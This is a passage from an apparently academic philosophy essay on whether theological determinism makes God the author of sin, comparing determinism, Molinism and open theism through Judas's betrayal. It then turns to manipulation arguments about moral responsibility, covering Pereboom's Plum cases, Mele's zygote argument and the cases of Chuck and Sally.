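Cottrell adds that although God made Adam good, Adam could sin because he had not yet seen this display of mercy, and that those who have seen all of it will never want to sin again.

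The second condition is hard to meet here, and Vicens doubts that forgiveness and mercy are worth the sins they require. A father who pushed his daughter into a river so that he could show his love by rescuing her would not be a better father. Christensen also thinks that the redeemed will love God more when they contemplate the torments of the damned, so some people would suffer for a good that others enjoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on providence uses a comparison more favorable to God, a general who loves his son but orders him to certain death to save a city. But a God who determines everything also sent the army besieging the city, which the general did not do.

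### Evil that good may come

Peter Byrne argues that good reasons would not be enough even if they met both conditions. He takes Paul's principle to mean that some acts, including murder, are too wicked to do for the sake of any good. Yet Byrne writes, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, that the God whom Paul Helm defends has "precisely planned, purposed, and necessitated acts of murder". If Byrne is right, the comparison with surgery fails, because operating on a patient who needs it is not the kind of act that the principle forbids.

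Helm (2009) replies that God willingly permits evil, and that permission does not pass down a chain of events as causation does. If God permits one event and that event causes another, it doesn't follow that God causes the second, since he may only have permitted the first to cause it. Helm concludes that critics who compare God to a puppeteer, a hypnotist or a programmer have misunderstood this kind of permission.

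Byrne complained that God plans and purposes murders as well as necessitating them, and Helm's account of permission answers only part of that charge. Suppose a prison governor learns that one inmate is about to kill another, and keeps quiet because he wants the victim dead. He has not caused the killing, but it serves his purpose, and he would be wicked even if Helm's account applied fully to him.

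Byrne also worries about how believers would take Helm's view that God hates and forbids murder in itself, and wants it only because his long-term good requires it. Byrne thinks murderers would find this comforting, since they could be sure they had done exactly what God planned, and that their victims would find it less comforting. A determinist can fairly answer that being useful to God is no excuse. In Genesis, Joseph tells the brothers who sold him into slavery that they meant it for evil and God meant it for good, which doesn't imply that they did right. But Joseph does say that God meant it, and Byrne objects to that.

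Helm's other reply is that the author-of-sin objection also applies to a God who leaves people free, since that God knowingly created and sustained Hitler, foresaw Auschwitz, and could have stopped it at any time. If this is right, people gain nothing by giving up determinism because of the objection.

### Judas under three kinds of providence

We can test Helm's counterattack on Judas's betrayal of Jesus. In the Gospels, Judas, one of the twelve disciples, hands Jesus over to the authorities for money. Determinists, Molinists and open theists can agree that Judas did this and that it was wrong, but they disagree about God's part in it.

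Molinists hold that God knows what Judas would freely do in each situation but does not make it true. They call this middle knowledge, because it comes between God's knowledge of necessary truths and his knowledge of his own decisions. God can keep Judas out of a situation in which he would betray Jesus, but he can't put Judas in that situation and have him freely stay loyal. Robert Adams objected that nothing could make claims about what Judas would freely do true, because neither Judas's character nor his situation settles what he will choose. Open theists hold that God can only estimate what Judas will do until Judas decides.

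| | Theological determinism | Molinism | Open theism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does God foresee? | The betrayal, with certainty, because he has decreed it | The betrayal, with certainty, because he knows what Judas would freely do and has chosen the situation | That Judas might betray Jesus, and how likely this is |
| What does God intend? | The betrayal, according to most critics; only the good in his plan, according to White | Perhaps only Judas's freedom and the goods that depend on it | Judas's freedom, and his loyalty if he will give it |
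| What does God control? | Judas's situation and his choice | Judas's situation, but not what he would choose in it | Much of Judas's situation; he can influence the choice but not settle it |
| What could God have prevented? | The betrayal, while leaving Judas free in the compatibilist sense | The betrayal, by choosing another situation or not creating Judas | The betrayal, by intervening when it became likely or by not creating free people |

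Judas is an awkward example for Molinists. Christians generally believe that God wanted Jesus to die for human sin. A Molinist can say that God didn't need Judas for this, because the authorities could have found Jesus without an informer. But whoever killed an innocent man would have sinned, so a God who planned the death seems to have planned on somebody's sin. This makes the Molinist God much more like the determinist God than he is in the case of an ordinary theft, which may have served no purpose of his.

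Open theists have a different difficulty, because Jesus predicted the betrayal. They can reply that in Matthew's account Judas had already agreed on his price, so Jesus only needed to know what Judas was planning.

### Are the rivals really no better off?

Edwards argued that opponents who accept God's foreknowledge share the Calvinist's difficulty, because they too believe that God took steps he knew would lead to sin. William Wainwright, whose version of the argument Vicens examines, thinks Edwards was half right. He imagines a machine that flashes red or green at random. If a clairvoyant tells someone that it will flash green, and he then switches it on, he doesn't cause it to flash green. Wainwright infers that the Molinist God is not the author of Judas's choice. But he thinks this makes no moral difference, because a man who watches a child drown in a shallow pool when he could easily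 save her seems as much to blame as if he had drowned her.

The philosopher Greg Welty makes a similar point with an example described in *Molinist Gunslingers Redux* (Keathley, 2018). A gun fires "Bullet Bills", living bullets from the Super Mario games, which Welty supposes have free will. The shooter knows that each bullet, if fired, will freely choose to kill the person he is aiming at. The bullets are guilty, but Welty cannot see how this makes the shooter any less guilty. He concludes that if Calvinism makes God the author of sin, so does Molinism.

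Keathley replies that Welty ignores where the evil intention comes from. On Molinism it begins with the sinner, whereas on determinism God ultimately implants it. This difference is real, but it would not get the shooter acquitted, because he didn't implant the bullet's intention either. He is guilty because he intends to kill the person in his sights. Welty's story therefore shows that the killer's free will doesn't excuse someone who wants a killing and knowingly arranges it. It doesn't show that someone who foresees a killing while pursuing a different goal is equally guilty, and Molinists can say that God relates to most sins in this second way.

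A determinist writing on the blog of the Evangelical Philosophical Society asks libertarians to name a moral difference between a God who causes a person to do evil to bring about some good and a God who "knowingly intends and permits" the same evil for the same good. There may well be no difference, but his wording assumes that God intends the evil in both cases. Byrne denies this, holding that the libertarian's God intends people to have the opportunity to choose and that the harm they do is incidental to God's purposes.

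Byrne relies on the principle of double effect, which sometimes allows people to cause a harm that it would be wrong to intend. In Aquinas's version, the act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the harm must not be the means to it, and the reason for accepting the harm must be proportionately serious. Wainwright objects that the principle applies only when every option is harmful, whereas God could have created no free creatures, or perhaps a less valuable world whose free creatures never sinned. Vicens answers that neither Aquinas's version nor a modern one by the philosopher Philippa Foot contains this restriction.

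The principle has other problems, though. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends seems to intend the harm to himself as a means, and we admire him for it. Vicens suggests an exception for harm to oneself, but killing in self-defence, which harms someone else, also seems permissible. She concludes that intending a harm may be no worse than foreseeing it, and that whether causing it is permissible may depend mainly on having a proportionate reason. She thinks libertarians still have the advantage, because they can explain why God could not get the good without allowing the evil.

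The distinction between causing and permitting hardly mattered in my example of the prison governor, because he permitted the killing so that it would happen. It also matters little when someone could prevent a harm without sacrificing anything, as with the child in the pool. It matters more when preventing a wrong would destroy something valuable that doesn't depend on the wrong. A mother who lets her grown son live alone may know that he will sometimes drink too much. She wants him to be independent, and he would be just as independent if he stayed sober. The Molinist God can give a similar reason for permitting many sins, but a compatibilist's God cannot, because he could have given the son the same independence and determined that he would stay sober.

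Open theists can add that God did not know, when he created the world, that Judas would betray anyone. The philosopher Edwin Curley thinks this makes matters worse, since it would be reckless to create free people without knowing whether they would destroy themselves. Thomas Flint, a Molinist, argues that any parent would rather know that her child will freely turn out well than hope for it. Open theists reply that God, like human parents, could not choose between knowing and hoping.

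In *An offer we can't refuse*, McAllister (2026) suggests how God could have some of this assurance without determining everything. He argues that a choice can be determined and still free if the person played a large enough part in freely shaping the character behind it. God could therefore guarantee that everyone eventually accepts salvation freely, by placing those who refuse in a hell where continued rebellion makes them more and more miserable. This would reduce the risk of final disaster, but it would not have stopped Judas. Even a God who did not foresee the betrayal at creation would have known of it once Judas made his bargain, so the comparison with the drowning child applies to God from then on.

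*Perfection and Providence* (2025) argues that we can't settle the matter by asking which of these Gods would be the most perfect, because the belief that God is perfect does not imply any theory of providence. The comparison with Judas at least suggests that Helm's counterattack is strongest against Molinists who believe that God wanted particular sins. In *Super Mario Strikes Back* (2018), McNabb, a Molinist, accepts Welty's conclusion but argues that Molinism is still better off, because a story in which God wins back people who left him freely is better than one in which he makes them leave and then makes them return.

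### Could God be above morality?

Some determinists think the search for God's reasons is unnecessary. They hold that moral duties come from God's commands, and that God, who gives the commands, is not subject to them. On this view, he could ordain Judas's betrayal without breaking any rule. Keathley mentions that the Calvinist writer R. C. Sproul Jr. was similarly confident, calling God "the culprit" who introduced evil into the world but maintaining that God had not sinned, since he is unable to. Keathley notes that most Calvinists have not followed Sproul.

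The standard objection comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it. If cruelty is wrong only because God forbids it, then it would have been right if he had commanded it. Defenders often reply that God's commands express his loving nature, so he would never command cruelty. This may save morality from being arbitrary, but it gives critics a standard for judging what God does. They can ask whether a loving God would ordain a murder, and the answer will still depend on his reasons.

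The reply also creates a problem for believers. If God cannot be morally blameworthy because morality does not apply to him, he cannot be morally praiseworthy either. People could still admire his power or be glad of what he gives them, as they might admire a storm or be glad of the rain. But worshippers also praise God for being just and merciful, and few would want to give that up.

James Anderson offers a more limited version, which Cottrell also adopts. Anderson develops the comparison with a novelist by distinguishing God's causation from causation within the world. God causes Adam to exist, to have his powers and to use them exactly as he does, but Anderson thinks this higher kind of causation does not make God guilty. It is not obvious why not, since we blame people who cause harm for what they knew and what they were trying to do, and a different kind of causation need not change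 either.

### If nobody deserves blame

As a hard determinist, Pereboom can answer that God causes no blameworthy acts, because nobody deserves blame in the basic sense. God's causing a murder is then more like his causing an earthquake, or the suffering of an animal attacked by a predator. Most believers already accept that God controls nature, so they must already explain why he allows or causes such things. On Pereboom's view, human sin adds no special problem about blame.

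The view has some appeal because it accepts the incompatibilist's intuition about human beings and needs no theory of how God can cause an act but not its guilt. But critics doubt that it can preserve religious life. Pereboom thinks that Judas could still feel guilty, in the sense of recognising that he had failed to live by his own principles, and that God could still forgive him by ceasing to treat the betrayal as a reason to be at odds with him. Justin Capes argues, in the collection that Furlong and Vicens edited, that hard determinism cannot account for divine forgiveness, and it is unclear what God would be forgiving if Judas deserved no blame.

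The defence also has a gap. Pereboom excuses human beings because something outside them determined what they did, but nothing outside God determined what he did, so the same excuse does not cover God, who planned every murder. The victims suffer just as much if their murderers are blameless, and we can still ask whether it was wrong to cause that suffering. Pereboom can answer with a theodicy, but then God's innocence depends on whether the theodicy succeeds.

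### Reasons that nobody can see

Skeptical theists believe that God has good reasons for evil but doubt that human beings could expect to know them. A small child may not see why her parents let a doctor hurt her, but this is poor evidence that they have no reason. Skeptical theists say the gap between our understanding and God's is at least as large. They also point out that the consequences of events are so tangled that nobody can tell what good a given evil will lead to.

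This is a modest and sensible reply to people who infer that a reason doesn't exist because they can't think of one. It is less useful against Byrne, because if some acts are too wicked to do for any good, it doesn't help that there may be goods we haven't thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that, by the same argument, a God whose purposes are beyond us might be far worse than he seems as well as far better.

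Critics also worry that skeptical theists would have no reason to prevent evil, since for all they know it serves some hidden good. The usual answer is that people should act on the reasons they have. Vicens thinks determinists can't give this answer. Suppose bystanders watched an attack on a child and did nothing. A libertarian can say that God had a reason to leave people free, and that the bystanders should still have stepped in, since nothing would have been lost if they had. A determinist believes God determined the attack because some greater good required it, so it would have been bad, all things considered, if anyone had stopped it.

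I don't think this shows that determinists should stand by during an attack. Nobody knows at the time whether God has determined that it will succeed or that a passer-by will stop it, so determinists have the same reason to help as everyone else. The argument is stronger as a point about how determinists should view the attack afterwards. Vicens says that they must be "double-minded", because they have to regret the attack as a sin and also welcome it as a necessary part of God's plan. Furlong raises a related worry, that determinists ought to respond to evil with joy and thanksgiving. Some libertarians face this too, since anyone who thinks, as McNabb does, that the best worlds contain Christ's death for sinners has some reason to be glad that people sinned.

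### Does sin show that determinism is false?

Talbott (2008), in *Why Christians Should Not Be Determinists*, argues that Christians should reject determinism even if compatibilists are right about free will. He reasons that sin exists and Christian teaching has always denied that God is its ultimate cause, so God does not determine everything. Talbott thinks that sin, as Christians understand it, is fundamentally opposed to God's will, which it could hardly be if God had determined every sinful choice.

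Talbott draws support from Augustine, whom determinists often claim as an ally. Augustine wrote that an evil will has no efficient cause, meaning that nothing produces it. On Talbott's reading of Augustine, even when God hardens a heart, he is responding to a corruption he did not cause. The Canons of Dort, a strict Calvinist statement of 1619, likewise say that the cause or guilt of sin is "no wise in God".

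Talbott uses a radium atom to show that God could permit what he does not cause. Suppose the atom changes state at random, with nothing determining the change. God did not cause the change, but he permitted it, because he could have prevented it by destroying the atom beforehand. God could permit an undetermined human choice in the same way. This gives permission a clear meaning that is hard for determinists to match.

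Determinists can reply, as McCann does, that an act is sinful because it breaks God's command, regardless of what God ultimately wills. This is consistent, but it makes God's opposition to sin rather weak, since he forbids acts that he himself wills and brings about. Determinists who accept, as Anderson does, that God is in some sense the author of sin can also reject Talbott's premise about the ultimate cause of sin. Talbott's argument is therefore most troubling for determinists who want to keep the traditional denial that God is the author of sin.

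Talbott has to explain why sin is so common if God did not determine it. He suggests that God could create independent, rational people only by letting their minds develop in ignorance and ambiguity, outside his direct control, where they would almost certainly go wrong. This would satisfy the first of Vicens's conditions, because God could not have created such people without the risk of sin. But Talbott offers little evidence for this beyond saying he sees no reason to think God could create a morally mature person in an instant. If God could have, then Talbott's God also had a less harmful way to make people, and we would want to know why he didn't use it.

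## Does an agent whose character was designed still answer for what he does?

Whether a criminal is to blame for his crime is a separate question from whether God had excellent reasons for ordaining it. In Visala's altered version of Exodus, Pharaoh refuses Moses because of a character God arranged for him. Philosophers now mostly discuss people like this Pharaoh without mentioning God. They imagine neuroscientists or a goddess who determine in advance what someone will do, and ask whether he is morally responsible for doing it.

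Critics of compatibilism use these stories in manipulation arguments. Compatibilists judge responsibility by how a person comes to act, but a skilled enough shaper could make sure that someone meets all their conditions. If that person is still not responsible, the conditions are too weak, and the critics argue that adding more won't help.

### Professor Plum

Pereboom's argument has four cases. In all of them Professor Plum murders Ms. White for selfish reasons, and in all of them he passes the main compatibilist tests. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, lists these tests. Plum's act flows from his character, he endorses the desire that moves him, his reasoning would respond to good reasons for sparing White, and he can grasp moral reasons and control himself by them. Cyr, in *Natural Compatibilists Should Be Theological Compatibilists*,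 goes through the cases in order:

- Case 1: Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain from a distance. They make his reasoning more selfish at the right moment, knowing that he will then decide to kill White.
- Case 2: Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and years later this leads him to the same decision.
- Case 3: Nobody touches Plum's brain, but the training practices of his community give him the same selfish habits of reasoning, with the same result.
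- Case 4: Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. The past and the laws of nature make him selfish, and he kills White.

In an early version of Case 1, the neuroscientists produced Plum's mental states from moment to moment. Critics objected that such a Plum was hardly an agent at all, so Pereboom now has them press a button once, just before Plum starts to think. His argument is then:

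1. Plum is not morally responsible for the murder in Case 1.
2. No difference between any case and the next could explain why Plum is responsible in the later one but not in the earlier one.
3. Therefore Plum is not responsible in Case 4.

Since the Plum of Case 4 could be anybody in a deterministic world, compatibilism would be false. Pereboom adds that the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision. He doesn't think it matters that some of these factors are people. He thinks Plum would be just as blameless if a machine that had come together by chance had done the neuroscientists' work.

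Many readers will hesitate to call Plum blameless in Case 3, because real communities do raise people to be selfish and we usually blame those people anyway. Pereboom can ask what makes Case 3 different from Case 2. But if the two are alike, he also has to explain why these readers shouldn't blame Plum in both.

### Diana and Ernie

The philosopher Alfred Mele uses a single story, which Fischer quotes in *The Zygote Argument remixed*. A goddess named Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. From the laws of nature and the present state of the universe, she works out that a zygote (a fertilized egg) with a particular structure, placed in a woman named Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about. Diana makes the zygote. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, is mentally healthy and self-controlled. He deliberates well, judges that a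 certain act would be best, and does it. Mele doesn't specify the act, but suppose that Ernie robs a bank.

Mele's zygote argument runs as follows:

1. Because of the way his zygote came about in his deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and not morally responsible for anything he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, normal zygotes in a deterministic universe do not come about in a significantly different way.
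3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is free or morally responsible.

To support premise 2, Mele describes a second deterministic universe in which Mary conceives the same zygote in the ordinary way and Ernie's life is the same in every detail. Ernie has no say in either universe over what caused his zygote, the rest of the world at that time, or the laws of nature. It is hard to see how an event before his life began could make him guilty of the robbery in one universe and innocent in the other. Mele does not accept the conclusion, because he is undecided about premise 1.

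This is a case of original design. Diana fixes Ernie's dispositions from the start of his existence, so he has no earlier self for her to override. Mele doubts that she manipulates Ernie, since he did not exist when she did her work. She resembles a God who only sets up the first state of a deterministic universe. The main difference is that Diana starts with a universe that already exists and adds one cell to it.

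Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, asks what is supposed to explain Ernie's lack of freedom. If it is determinism alone, only people who already reject compatibilism will accept premise 1. If it is determinism combined with Diana's plan, half of the explanation doesn't apply to ordinary people in a deterministic universe, and premise 2 fails. The remaining possibility is that the plan alone makes Ernie unfree. Kearns tests this by imagining a universe that isn't deterministic, where Ernie has a small chance of becoming incapacitated every few seconds but never does. Even if Diana's plan makes this Ernie unfree, Kearns sees no reason to think that such a plan is relevantly similar to determinism.

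Kearns's dilemma is effective against the words "because of" in premise 1, but less so against a critic who only claims that Ernie is not responsible and looks for the explanation afterwards. People are often more confident that a trial was unfair than they are about what made it unfair. The critic must then show that determinism explains Ernie's lack of responsibility better than Diana's plan does, as Pereboom tries to do for Plum.

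### Chuck, Sally and bypassing

In another pair of Mele's cases, the shaper arrives much later. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) opens with them. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was much younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but was not wholehearted about it, so he freely set out to become wholehearted, and succeeded. Today he stalks and kills a homeless man. Sweet Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth when she went to bed last night, and her values ruled out any desire to hurt someone seriously. While she slept, a team of psychologists replaced those values with Chuck's but left her memories intact. Sally wakes up wanting to kill her neighbor George, which surprises her. She thinks it over, finds that the desire fits everything she now cares about, and kills him that afternoon.

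Chuck and Sally have much the same values when they kill, and they may reason equally well. But many people judge that Chuck is responsible and Sally is not. If this judgment is right, responsibility depends on more than the state of a person's mind at the time of the act.

One explanation is bypassing, which means giving someone values without using their own capacity to assess them and accept or reject them. The psychologists did this to Sally by operating on her in her sleep. If they had tried to argue her into Chuck's values, she would have been horrified. Chuck, by contrast, used his own capacities to become what he is.

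Bypassing can't always excuse people, because it happens to everyone. Mele imagines Carl, who has given up snacks for six months but still gets occasional, resistible urges to eat them. A manipulator flashes subliminal "snack" messages that give him one more urge of the same strength about once a day, and Carl gives in to about 5% of these extra urges. It would be strange if his responsibility for eating a snack depended on whether the manipulator had caused the urge. Defenders of the bypassing view therefore add that the change must be significant, as Sally's was.

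The bypassing view also covers cases with no manipulator. Natalie is as sweet as Sally was until an electromagnetic storm passes over her house one night and changes her values in the same way. She too wakes up, deliberates, and kills her neighbor. Most people who excuse Sally will want to excuse Natalie, and a defender of the bypassing view can do so for the same reason, since the storm also bypassed her judgement.

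But bypassing does not excuse Ernie, so if he is not responsible, it must be for another reason. When Diana made his zygote, he had no values to replace and no capacity to assess values. He developed that capacity later and used it as other people do, keeping some of the values he grew up with and perhaps rejecting others.

Some philosophers accept that Ernie is responsible and Sally isn't. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, describes a similar view held by Fischer. Fischer thinks Plum is responsible in Case 2, where the intentional shaping comes only at the beginning of his life, as in Leibniz's theological determinism, but not in Case 1, because the process that produces his decision there is not his own. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility*, Fischer (2021) agrees with Mele that responsibility depends on a person's history, but he leans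 towards a positive condition (something the history must include) over a negative one (something it must not include).

### The hard line

Michael McKenna, a compatibilist, named the two main replies to manipulation arguments. Philosophers who take the hard line reject the first premise and hold that the manipulated person is responsible. Those who take the soft line reject the second premise and hold that this person differs in a relevant way from an ordinary determined person. A philosopher can use different replies for different cases, as Fischer does in taking the hard line on Ernie and the soft line on Case 1.

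Harry Frankfurt almost always took the hard line. *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply* (Moore 2024) quotes him as saying that a manipulator may give someone a new character, and that the person "is then morally responsible for the choices and the conduct" that follow from it. On this view, even Sally is a murderer. Frankfurt reasoned that circumstances beyond our control form all of us, and that it is irrelevant whether they include somebody's plan.

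McKenna makes the position easier to accept by reading Pereboom's cases backwards. An open-minded person who looks at Case 4 first has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible. If each case is relevantly like the next, this person has no decisive reason to deny it in Case 1 either.

Fischer does the same with Ernie. John and Mary conceive Ernie by accident when their contraception fails. Nobody would think this affects Ernie's responsibility for something he does thirty years later. It wouldn't matter either if they had wanted a baby, or a certain kind of baby, or had even intended that their child would one day do this very thing. Fischer then puts Diana in their place. In a second story, a robot in a fertility clinic implants the zygote after running a random-number generator, and Fischer replaces the robot with Diana too. He concludes that starting with Diana leads to one verdict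 and starting with the parents leads to the opposite one, and that neither starting point is better. He calls this a dialectical stalemate.

The story of John and Mary is weaker than it looks. We ignore parents' plans partly because parents can't carry them out. If a couple believe that having sex at a particular moment will produce a bank robber in thirty years, they are wrong or right only by luck. Diana can reliably get what she wants, and that ability is what worries people who think Ernie is not responsible. The robot story avoids this problem because it changes only who implants the zygote. But a reader who excuses Ernie in the original story may well excuse him here too once Diana appears.

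Cyr has a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on where we start. He considers the first act for which Plum is responsible. Little Plum wants to snatch his sister's toy but decides not to, because it would upset her and he wants to please their father. Nobody controls the character he starts with, so compatibilists must allow that Plum can be responsible without that control. A second little Plum is exactly like the first, except that neuroscientists programmed him. The programmed boy has just as much control over whether he takes the toy, and the same will be true of everything the two do later. Cyr concludes that they must be equally responsible.

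If Cyr is right, compatibilists can't excuse people whom God determines while blaming people whom nature determines. Gary Watson had similarly argued that a powerful enough being could create a deterministic world in which people meet whatever conditions a compatibilist sets for responsibility. Katherin Rogers, who is not a determinist, also accepts the link between the two kinds of determinism, but uses it to argue against compatibilism. She imagines that God arranges everything and then disappears, leaving the causes to unfold. She thinks people in that world would not be responsible for the murders they commit, so people in a deterministic world without God would not be responsible either.

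Cyr assumes that a person's responsibility depends on how much control he has and what he knows. Some opponents will say that it also depends on his history, even where that history makes no difference to his control. Cyr finds this ad hoc without some deeper explanation. It is fair to ask for one, but he could make the same complaint about many historical distinctions that people accept. For example, a forged signature doesn't bind the person it names, even if it looks just like a real one.

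### Is the hard line believable?

Defenders of the hard line point out that people sometimes change radically without any manipulator. In *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, Cyr tells Mele's story of Beth, a student with many interests. Her professor has neuroscientists secretly make her care more about her studies, and she then skips a camping trip and offends her friends. Nomy Arpaly replies that some religious conversions are as inexplicable and uninvited as Beth's change. McKenna mentions partygoers who find one day that they have become workaholics, and people with no interest in children whose plans change completely when they first see their own baby. We usually hold such people responsible for what they do next.

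These examples help with Beth more than with Sally. New parents don't usually wake up willing to commit a crime that would have been unthinkable the night before, and if one did, we would suspect an illness. The examples also don't involve another person's plan, so they won't persuade anyone who thinks the plan is what removes responsibility.

Another defence is to look at things from the manipulated person's side. Sofia Jeppsson uses the Hologram Doctor, a character in a television series whom an engineer programmed. As viewers follow the Doctor weighing his options, they stop thinking about his programming. This shows that a programmed character can seem like a full agent, but the programming may still be relevant, since viewers may have forgotten about it.

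Moore attacks the hard line with a case he calls the Body Manipulator. A mad scientist moves Plum's arm so that it shoots White, though Plum has no wish to kill her. Everyone agrees that Plum is not responsible. In each later case the scientist intervenes one step further back in the chain of causes, until he is manipulating Plum's brain. Moore argues that Plum is still not responsible in the last case. A hard-liner can answer that at some point in the series the shooting starts to come from Plum's own desires and reasoning, which is where compatibilists have always said responsibility begins. The series may make readers less confident of that answer, but it doesn't refute it.

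The hard line also has milder versions. McKenna once suggested that people like Sally are just as responsible for what they do as people like Chuck, but responsible for fewer things, because Chuck also answers for having made himself a killer. In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr report that other philosophers think manipulated people are responsible to a lesser degree. Montminy and Tinney, for example, argue that Plum in Case 1 is less to blame because doing the right thing is harder for him than for most people.

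Patrick Todd uses such concessions to argue against compatibilism. He argues that critics need only show that Ernie is less blameworthy than usual. If Ernie is no different from other people whose actions are determined, determinism makes everybody less blameworthy, which Todd thinks a compatibilist can't accept. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that a compatibilist can accept it, because people who deserve less blame can still deserve some. This seems right, though it would mean that if determinism is true, we blame one another too much.

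### Being subject to another's will

Soft-liners who want to excuse Ernie usually point to Diana's role as what distinguishes him from an ordinary agent. De Marco and Cyr call these views manipulator-focused because they explain a person's lack of responsibility by his relation to whoever manipulated him. Schlosser, for example, argues in *Manipulation and the zygote argument* that the second premise of Mele's argument is false, since Diana rigged Ernie's zygote to interact with his circumstances so that he would do what she wanted, whereas nobody rigs an ordinary zygote.

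In Gideon Yaffe's more realistic example, a captor keeps a boy in a dark room from an early age to make him too docile ever to rebel against a certain monarch. Another boy suffers the same confinement through misfortune and turns out the same. Yaffe thinks the first boy is less free because "fewer lives are available" to him. If he had begun to develop differently, his captor would have corrected him.

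As De Marco and Cyr point out, this can't be the whole explanation of Sally's case. If the psychologists died right after operating, she would seem no more responsible. Frankfurt's best-known thought experiment raises another problem. A neuroscientist watches Frank, ready to step in if Frank is not going to make a certain choice, but Frank makes it on his own and the neuroscientist does nothing. Frank also has fewer lives available to him, yet he seems fully responsible. Yaffe could add that the manipulator must actually intervene.

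Robyn Repko Waller holds that a person deserves less blame for an act if someone else effectively intended him to do it and intervened to bring it about, unless he got the other person to intend it. These conditions cover Ernie, but they also cover someone who eats a chocolate bar because a friend suggested it. Waller can say that the friend reduces the eater's responsibility only slightly, but her conditions don't explain why Diana should reduce Ernie's so much more.

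Eric Barnes and Marcela Herdova give different explanations. Barnes holds that a fully free person must be able, in circumstances not too different from his own, to act in a way that his community did not communicate to him, and he counts Diana as part of Ernie's community. De Marco and Cyr find it unclear how building a zygote communicates anything. Herdova thinks that Ernie is Diana's tool. She lists features that help make one person another's tool, such as that the controller acts covertly, that the controller has an interest in the result, and that the person controlled would have acted differently if the controller had wanted him to.

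Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias have worked out the most detailed view of this kind. They hold that a person is fully responsible for an act only if his own decision is its causal source, meaning the earlier cause with the strongest link to it. A link is strong when changes in the cause predict changes in the effect, as a champion darts player's choice of target predicts where the dart will land, and when it holds under varied conditions. A shot to the heart kills in more circumstances than a shot to the leg, because somebody with a leg wound might reach a doctor in time.

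In their example, just after Ernie decides to act, he gets a message that his sister has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets what he was going to do. In those conditions, his decision would not have led to the act. Diana would have foreseen the message and built a different zygote, so her decision has the stronger link to the act and is its causal source. In an ordinary deterministic world, no earlier cause adjusts in this way, and the person's own decision is the source. Tierney and Glick object with the case of a mob boss who orders a hitman to kill somebody. The boss's decision predicts the death across more circumstances, but the hitman's decision better predicts when and how the victim dies, so it is unclear which decision is the source.

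### Turner's independent compatibilism

Jason Turner's view bears most directly on God. His *Compatibilism and the Free Will Defense* (2013) retells Mele's story with two women in two deterministic worlds. Anna and Betty are exact duplicates, and both rob a bank. The only difference is that before Betty was conceived, a goddess adjusted the world so that Betty would commit the robbery. Turner compares acting freely to being a genuine Rembrandt, which even a perfect copy is not, because it lacks the right history. In his view, Betty also lacks the right history, because the goddess had already made her decision for her.

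He calls this position independent compatibilism. A free act can be determined, but it must not depend on another's will. More exactly, an agent does not act freely if someone else arranged things to get him to do that act, knowing that the arrangement would determine him to do it. Anna can therefore be free even though determinism is true in her world.

Turner uses this principle to give compatibilists a version of the free-will defence, which most people think only incompatibilists can use. If God picked a deterministic world because everyone in it would act rightly, he would be making their decisions for them and they would not be free. He might instead set only the probability of each starting arrangement of particles, choosing the probabilities that gave the best prospects, and let one arrangement come about by chance. People's acts would still be determined, but God would not have chosen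 the arrangement in order to bring about those acts. Judisch (2008), in *Theological determinism and the problem of evil*, had already argued from principles a compatibilist can accept that theological determinism conflicts with freedom because God intentionally necessitates what people do.

Turner's principle applies only to acts the shaper intended, so it doesn't count equally against every kind of theological determinism. White holds that God determines sins without intending them. If he is right, the principle gives Judas no excuse for betraying Jesus, but it means the other disciples aren't responsible for any loyalty that God determined and intended. This is close to what the Westminster divines wanted, with sin belonging to the creature and goodness to God. But it depends on the claim that God doesn't intend sins, which Pruss and Furlong find difficult to defend.

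Cyr's main objection is that the principle gives no reason why Betty is less free, since she has exactly as much control over the robbery as Anna. Turner can reply that dependence on another's will is the reason, just as forgery is the reason a copy isn't a Rembrandt. This reply will probably satisfy only people who already thought that a plan made before Betty's life began could take away her freedom.

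### Storms, accidents and lucky surgeons

Natalie's case is a problem for all these manipulator-focused views. She has no excuse under them because no one manipulated her, even though the storm did to her what the psychologists did to Sally. Supporters are often willing to accept this result. They could say that Natalie suffered a misfortune but, unlike Sally, was not taken over by anyone.

De Marco and Cyr try to show that the problem is much wider, with new cases in which there is a manipulator but things don't go as planned:

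- After killing George, Sally notices that another neighbor, Henry, has seen her dispose of the body, so she kills him too. The psychologists neither intended nor foresaw the second killing.
- The psychologists want Sally to kill George, but they are not very good at their work and she kills Henry instead.
- The psychologists go to the wrong address and operate on Sally by mistake. She kills George, whom they had no plans for.

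Anyone who excuses the original Sally will probably excuse her in these cases too. But nobody intended what she did, so neither Waller's view nor Turner's principle excuses her. It would be odd to call Sally a murderer on the grounds that the psychologists had someone else in mind.

Two other cases raise problems for Deery and Nahmias's view. In the first, a beginner in neurosurgery tries to turn a sweet woman named Nelida into a killer and succeeds by pure luck. Most of his later patients die. On their view, his decision is only weakly linked to Nelida's crime, since almost any change would have made him fail, so her own decision counts as the source and she is responsible. In the second, a man named Mac is driving with a value-changing machine in his truck when a falling coffee cup sets it off. The beam happens to hit Claudia, asleep on a passing bus, and she later kills her neighbor. If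 Mac had no plans for Claudia, their view makes her responsible. If he was already on his way to her home to change her values in the same way, his intention may count as the source, in which case she is not responsible. De Marco and Cyr find it strange that Mac's plans should make a difference, since the accident was the same.

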